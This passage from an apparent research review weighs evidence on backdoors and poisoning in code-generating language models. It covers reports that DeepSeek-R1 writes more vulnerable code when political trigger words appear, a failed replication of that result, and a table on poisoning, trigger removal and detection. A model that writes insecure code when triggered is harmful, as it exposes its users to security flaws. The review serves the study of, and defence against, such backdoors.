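One attempt to reproduce the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tested two of the triggers, using a language model as judge and static analysis, and found no noticeable difference from the control. But the first test had only 100 answers per condition. If CrowdStrike's rates were correct, a test of that size would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. The judge also rated 85% of the code vulnerable without any trigger,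 compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, so the tasks or the grading must have been very different. gersonkroiz warns that the methods used may explain the failure.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have given certain words negative associations, which then affected the code. The effect would then be a natural backdoor, or perhaps just a bias, since the model also writes vulnerable code without those words.

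*R1dacted* (2025) provides some support for the political part of this explanation. It reports that DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored its answers much less often than R1 on the same 10,030 prompts. However, the researchers had selected those prompts because R1 tended to censor them, so almost any other model would look less restrictive. The comparison also doesn't cover insecure code.

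CrowdStrike found that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger biases than R1 did. This is plausible, because Chen and colleagues found that natural backdoors can pass from one code model to another through this kind of training. CrowdStrike's finding means that a smaller model is not necessarily safer.

### Which inferences hold?

In the table below, "small" means up to about 2 billion parameters. Almost all the larger models are still far smaller than a leading coding assistant.

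| Type of finding | Evidence at small scale | Evidence at large scale | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates need a baseline | Clean defect detectors miss many defects | DeepSeek-R1's code is vulnerable 19% of the time without trigger words | Supported |
| A small number of poisoned samples can be enough | Fewer than ten in some code summarizers | 250 documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Supported, but untested for insecure code |
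| A backdoor can survive the removal of most of the poison | Spectral signatures on code summarizers | No comparable test with retraining | Untested |
| Dropping nonfunctional wording from a request blocks the trigger | Attack success falls from 79% to 3% | It falls from 94% to 4% at 14 billion | Supported for one fixed target in Verilog |
| Gradient search can recover a backdoor | EliBadCode works on classifiers and code search | Three methods score 0 on 20 code generators | Contradicted for code generation |
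| Weights alone can reveal a backdoor | Khilar finds a trigger token in 14 of 14 cases | TrojAI's methods get worse as models grow | Contradicted for TrojAI's methods, untested for Khilar's |
| Unlearning can remove a backdoor | EliBadCode greatly weakens attacks on defect detectors | A stand-in trigger usually works at 8 billion, but traces can remain | Supported for tool use, untested for insecure code |
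| Backdoors get stronger with size | TrojanedCM's two model families disagree | Stronger attacks at 14 billion; most persistent in the largest *Sleeper Agents* models | Supported in two studies, but not a general rule |
| Unpoisoned models can have triggers | Success rates of up to 74% in defect detection | A rise of 8 points in DeepSeek-R1, with one failed replication | Supported for small models, unsettled for large ones |
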